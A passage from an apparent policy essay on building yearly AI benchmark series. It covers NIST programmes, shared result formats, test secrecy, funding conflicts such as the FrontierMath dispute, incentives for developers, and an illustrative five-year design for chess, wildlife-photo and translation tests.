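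The network's guidance does not cover how to build a test or interpret its results. A yearly series needs rules for both, because its organisers must replace old items and compare scores from before and after the change. Another NIST report, AI 800-3, covers some of the statistics and analyses 22 language models on three benchmarks. Its method also estimates each item's difficulty, which helps organisers choose anchor items.

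Other NIST projects have different aims. The TEVV-Athlon framework, which NIST (2026) announced in August, helps organisations build assessments for their own uses of AI. This may help a hospital choose a system, but if every hospital builds a different test, nobody can combine the results into a series. NIST has also published an outline for a general standard on AI testing. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026) asks for comments by 22 February on a further draft about uplift, which is how much AI helps people do a task. "SI" presumably stands for super intelligence, which is now a topic on NIST's website.

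### A shared format for results

Researchers have made more progress on a common way of recording results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, a language model with two published MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8. The difference came from the testing software, which a table of scores would not normally show.

Their standard record includes who ran the test, whether that was the developer, how the tester accessed the model, which settings applied and what the metric means. It can also include the answer to every item. Nobody may alter a record once the project has accepted it, and corrections are added separately. A reader checking an old forecast can therefore see which scores were available when it was made.

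The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched the project in February 2026. By May its database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. In September, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) described the coalition's joint work with the AI Security Institute.

The database grew quickly partly because it accepts incomplete records. Contributors can leave out settings they do not know, so a forecaster may be unable to explain why the same model has two different scores. A shared format for recording tests also does not ensure that developers test their models in the same way.

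### Government monitoring

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that AI was changing too fast for the usual ways of making policy, and that governments should build permanent capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. They suggested starting with pilot projects.

Governments have since put part of this into practice. The AI Security Institute publishes a *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the United States, NIST (2026) lists tracking competition with China among its AI centre's tasks. NIST also reports that the centre evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. But evaluating important models as they appear produces a yearly series only if the evaluators also keep the test and procedure the same.

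The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST announced in July 2026, comes closer to what forecasters of narrow tasks need. It uses private datasets, and NIST (2026) plans a public leaderboard that will show the uncertainty of each score. AITE started with results from a single model on three tests, which cover quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos. NIST wants to expand it to hundreds of tests in four phases but has not set dates for them. Its road map has no plan for rerunning old models or for linking retired tests to their replacements.

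### Fixed or fresh items, public or secret

A fixed test gives the simplest comparisons, but its questions can leak, and scores eventually get too close to the maximum to show further progress. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the firm's current index and 14 retired ones, at least four of which are earlier versions of current tests. Replacing tests this often leaves forecasters with only short series of comparable scores, as it does in the AI Index.

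Fresh items limit leaks, but organisers then have to work out whether higher scores come from better systems or easier items, as CASP's assessors do. Replacing most items each year and keeping a minority as anchors gives a programme some protection against leaks and some basis for comparing years. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular refreshes or rotating hidden subsets. They also want benchmark makers to write rules for revision and retirement while still designing the test. Otherwise, organisers will make these decisions after seeing the scores, when a change will help some developers and hurt others.

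Organisers also have to decide how hard the test should be at the start. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% when a benchmark is released. FrontierMath Tier 4 met this condition with a best score of about 5%, but GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of it 14 months later. A test on which every system scores 1% is also little help in ranking them. For a yearly series, it seems safer to include easy, medium and hard items from the start and report a score for each group.

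Secrecy keeps test items out of training data, but publishing them lets outsiders find mistakes, as they did in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Humanity's Last Exam. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the live items secret while publishing the procedures, under independent governance. Organisers could also publish each item when they retire it, so that outsiders can check the test's quality after a delay of a year or two.

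Test questions are harder to keep secret when the model is closed. A tester who queries a closed model over the internet sends every question to the developer's servers, so the organisers need a contract that bars the developer from keeping the questions or training on them. In AITE, developers instead submit their models to NIST's isolated environment. According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects both the models and the data as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive government material.

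### Who runs the test, and on what budget

Letting developers report their own scores is fast and inexpensive. They know how to get the best performance from their models and can test models that outsiders cannot use, but they also choose the settings and decide whether to publish the result. A neutral tester can apply the same rules to everyone and publish disappointing scores, though it may use a closed model badly. Organisers can reduce that risk by letting each developer supply a prompt and scaffold for the tester to run.

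The computing budget involves a similar trade-off. A fixed budget may be too small for a system that benefits from long reasoning. In a best-effort test, developers may spend whatever they like, so the yearly gain includes the effect of any increase in spending. A programme can run both tests if it records the cost of each, and the fixed-budget scores can continue even if best-effort spending rises sharply.

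### Who pays, and the FrontierMath dispute

Esposito and Zhang make an economic argument for public funding. A benchmark's maker earns only a fraction of what the benchmark's accuracy is worth to everyone who uses the results. The maker will therefore stop investing when another dollar would bring it less than a dollar in income, even if society would still gain more than a dollar. Suppose that better test items would cost $300,000 and be worth $1 million to all users combined, and that the maker would earn 20% of that value. It would receive $200,000, for a net loss of $100,000, so it would not write them.

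The model leaves out volunteers, who kept the Swedish chess list going for decades, but it fits tests that need paid experts. Public funding can last, as it did for CASP, which the US National Institutes of Health supported for many years. But governments also change their priorities. NIST's AI centre has had three names since it started as the US AI Safety Institute, and the international network used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Charities can act faster, but their grants often cover only the start of a project. The Open Philanthropy Project supported EFF's tracker, which was active for one year.

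Developers have the money to pay for good tests and a strong interest in having them, but they also have a stake in the results. OpenAI commissioned 300 mathematics problems from Epoch AI for FrontierMath and owns them. Epoch AI did not mention OpenAI's funding when it introduced the benchmark in November 2024. It disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved no more than 2%.

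Critics objected that some of the mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying for them. They also pointed out that OpenAI, unlike its competitors, could read most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and conceded that Epoch AI should have insisted on being open with the contributors. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was holding some back to check OpenAI's results.

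When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI measured a score of about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed, so this score is not good evidence of cheating. Later results on Tier 4 do not suggest cheating either, since GPT-5.4 Pro did no better on the problems OpenAI could see than on those it could not. Still, outsiders had to rely on a verbal promise. A written contract could have banned training on the problems, allowed disclosure from the first day and given every developer the same access.

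The same question arises with Scale AI, one of the makers of Humanity's Last Exam. Meta, which develops AI models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. Scale has published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with NIST's AI centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark should help government agencies judge the risks of AI models. Its users should know about Meta's stake, though the stake does not make the test unfair. If a programme needs developers' money, it could charge all of them the same fee and let an independent board spend it.

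### What could bring developers in

A neutral, well-funded test is of little use if few developers take it. NIST reported in November 2025 that five organisations took part in the pilot of its earlier ARIA programme and submitted seven applications.

Prizes can attract small teams. In 2025 the ARC Prize, a contest in solving visual puzzles, offered $700,000 for a score of 85%. Entries had to run offline on limited hardware, so the leading closed models could not compete. Such a contest can measure progress under those limits, but large AI companies are unlikely to hand over a valuable model for a sum that is small to them.

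Purchasing rules could have more influence on large companies. According to NIST, its AI centre has agreed to support evaluation when US agencies buy AI through USAi, a government platform. Governments could go further and buy only from developers that take a named test every year. Developers would then have a reason to enter even when they expect a poor score, but also a stronger reason to tune their models to the test.

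Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As El Filali and Bedar point out, the law does not specify what such an evaluation should contain, so two developers can both comply and publish scores that nobody can compare. It would be more practical for the law to name an organisation that chooses the test and can change it under published rules than to name a benchmark. A named benchmark would solve the problem for a while, but legislators might take years to replace it after it saturated.

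Prestige has worked well as an incentive to enter CASP, where success can make a research group's reputation, but it gives the least encouragement to developers that expect to come last. If those developers stay away, the yearly results can still track the best system, but the median will be too high. Organisers can limit selective reporting by requiring entrants to agree to publication before they see their scores.

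Confidential testing attracts developers and may give testers access to models that the public cannot use, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the work. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let NIST's AI centre evaluate their models, Defense One reports. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the US government declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework. The government had reached an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project in September, after a lawsuit over the records.

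Delaying publication could satisfy both developers and forecasters in many cases. If testers published each score and procedure after a year, developers could keep an unreleased model secret while secrecy still mattered commercially. Forecasters would get the information late, but they would have a complete series.

### The cost of human comparisons

A programme that wants to compare AI with people must also pay the people. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. With 50 such tasks and three people on each, the cost is

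$$50 \times 3 \times 160 \times \$50 = \$1.2 \text{ million}$$

This pays for 24,000 hours, or about 12 people working full-time for a year. At the same hourly rate, the 2,529 hours behind METR's first horizon series would have cost about $126,000. The 24,000 hours are enough only if every attempt succeeds. METR calculates the length of a task from successful attempts, so if half the attempts failed after the full 160 hours, getting three successes per task would cost $2.4 million.

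METR staff describe obstacles besides money. They say that inventing many new tasks is difficult, and that their existing data on how long tasks take people, which are still incomplete, took several researcher-years to collect. Most work that takes a person more than 16 hours depends on other people or on earlier work, so it is hard to turn into a self-contained test. METR and Epoch AI made a set of long programming tasks called MirrorCode, but it was less representative than METR's existing tasks, and AI systems seem to have partly saturated it before it was finished. Lee adds that many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to spend several weeks on one task.

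Short, narrow tasks are far cheaper. If an expert needs 30 seconds to name the species in a photograph, 4,000 photographs take 33 hours and cost about $1,700 at METR's minimum rate. Five experts could each do the whole test for little more than the price of one 160-hour attempt.

### A design for five years

The following design covers chess, naming species in wildlife photographs, and English-to-Swahili translation. The numbers are illustrative, and another programme could reasonably choose different ones.

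| | Chess | Photographs | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items each year | 500 opening positions | 4,000 photographs | 1,000 passages of about 100 words |
| Kept from last year as anchors | 250 (50%) | 1,000 (25%) | 200 (20%) |
| Archived systems rerun each year | 4 | 25 | 4 |
| Fixed budget for each entrant | 5 minutes per side per game | $1 per 1,000 photographs | $10 per 1,000 passages |
| Gain detected four times in five | 12 rating points | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |

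The last row assumes that about 70% of the chess games end in draws and that systems score around 80% on the other two tasks. It covers only chance error.

**Chess.** Each entrant plays every opening twice, once with each colour, against each of the four archived programs. The resulting 4,000 games are usually enough to detect a gain of about 14 points, the average yearly rise in the top rating on the Swedish list between 2019 and 2023. In the first year, the organisers buy enough identical computers to last for five, including spares. At up to 10 minutes a game, one entrant needs about 670 hours, or three days if ten games run at once. For the best-effort version, entrants play a tenth as many games with ten times as long to think, which takes the same machine time but gives a less precise rating.

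If more than 80% of games end in draws, the organisers add sharper openings the following year. Every entrant and archived program then plays both the old and the new openings, and the organisers report the two ratings separately. If an archived program falls more than 400 points behind the leader, the organisers replace it with a stronger one after both have played in the same year's test.

**Photographs.** Biologists take new pictures every year, identify the species on the spot and keep the pictures offline. A system chooses from a list of 1,000 species. The organisers collect more pictures than they need and sort them by difficulty, using 15 old systems whose weights they have stored. A picture is easy if at least 11 of these systems identify the species correctly, medium if 5 to 10 do, and hard if fewer than 5 do. The yearly test contains 1,000 easy, 2,000 medium and 1,000 hard pictures.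 Experts check that a person could identify the species in every hard picture, because the old systems would also fail on pictures that are impossible to identify.

The organisers leave the other ten archived systems out of the sorting and run them on the finished test alongside the new entrants. If they used the same systems for both sorting and comparison, some pictures would be classed as hard because those systems had failed on them by chance, and new systems would seem better by comparison. Running all 25 archived systems on 4,000 pictures would cost about $100 at the fixed budget.

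The organisers can use the anchors to check for leaks. Suppose last year's best system scores 80% on both the 1,000 old pictures and the 3,000 new ones, while this year's scores 88% on the old and 84% on the new. The gain is 4 points larger on the old pictures, or about 2.7 standard errors, so the organisers should suspect a leak and use only the new pictures to measure progress. They publish each picture after its second year.

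When the best system scores above 90% on one group of pictures, the organisers halve that group the next year and replace the removed pictures with a harder group, which they define using a more recent set of archived systems. The rest of the old group stays in the test for the remainder of the five years, so its series of results continues.

For the translation task, professional writers supply the passages, and the organisers do not publish a passage until they retire it. Three bilingual judges mark each translation without knowing which system produced it, and they see translations from old and new systems mixed together. A translation passes if at least two of the judges find no serious error.

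On the 200 anchor passages, the judges also grade the archived systems' translations from the year before. Because these translations have not changed, a drop in their pass rate from 80% last year to 75% this year would mean that the judges have become stricter.

Imaginary results show how an archived system separates progress from changes in the passages and the judging:

| Year | Year one's best system | This year's best system | Gain since year one |
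|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 2 | 68% | 73% | 5 |
| 3 | 71% | 80% | 9 |
| 4 | 66% | 79% | 13 |
| 5 | 69% | 85% | 16 |

The best raw score rises by 7 points in year three and falls by 1 in year four. Measured against the stored system, the yearly gains are 5, 4, 4 and 3 points. The shrinking gains could be due to chance, so they don't show that progress slowed, but the total gain of 16 points is clear. The organisers have to be able to store the first system, so if the best one is closed, they use the best open-weight system as the reference.

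Judging is the largest recurring cost. Ten entrants each submit a fixed-budget and a best-effort translation of every passage, and four archived systems add one each, making 24 translations per passage. If each judge needs three minutes per translation, judging takes 3,600 hours a year and costs $180,000 at $50 an hour, or $900,000 over five years. When the best system passes 90%, the organisers take half of the passages from harder material, such as legal documents and dialogue in dialect. They score the two halves separately. Each half has only 500 passages, so the smallest gain they can reliably detect rises from 3.5 points to about 5.

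For all three tasks, the organisers record the hardware, running time, price and number of attempts for every result, so that nobody mistakes cheaper hardware for better systems. They also publish the rules, including the thresholds for harder items, before the first entrant takes the test.
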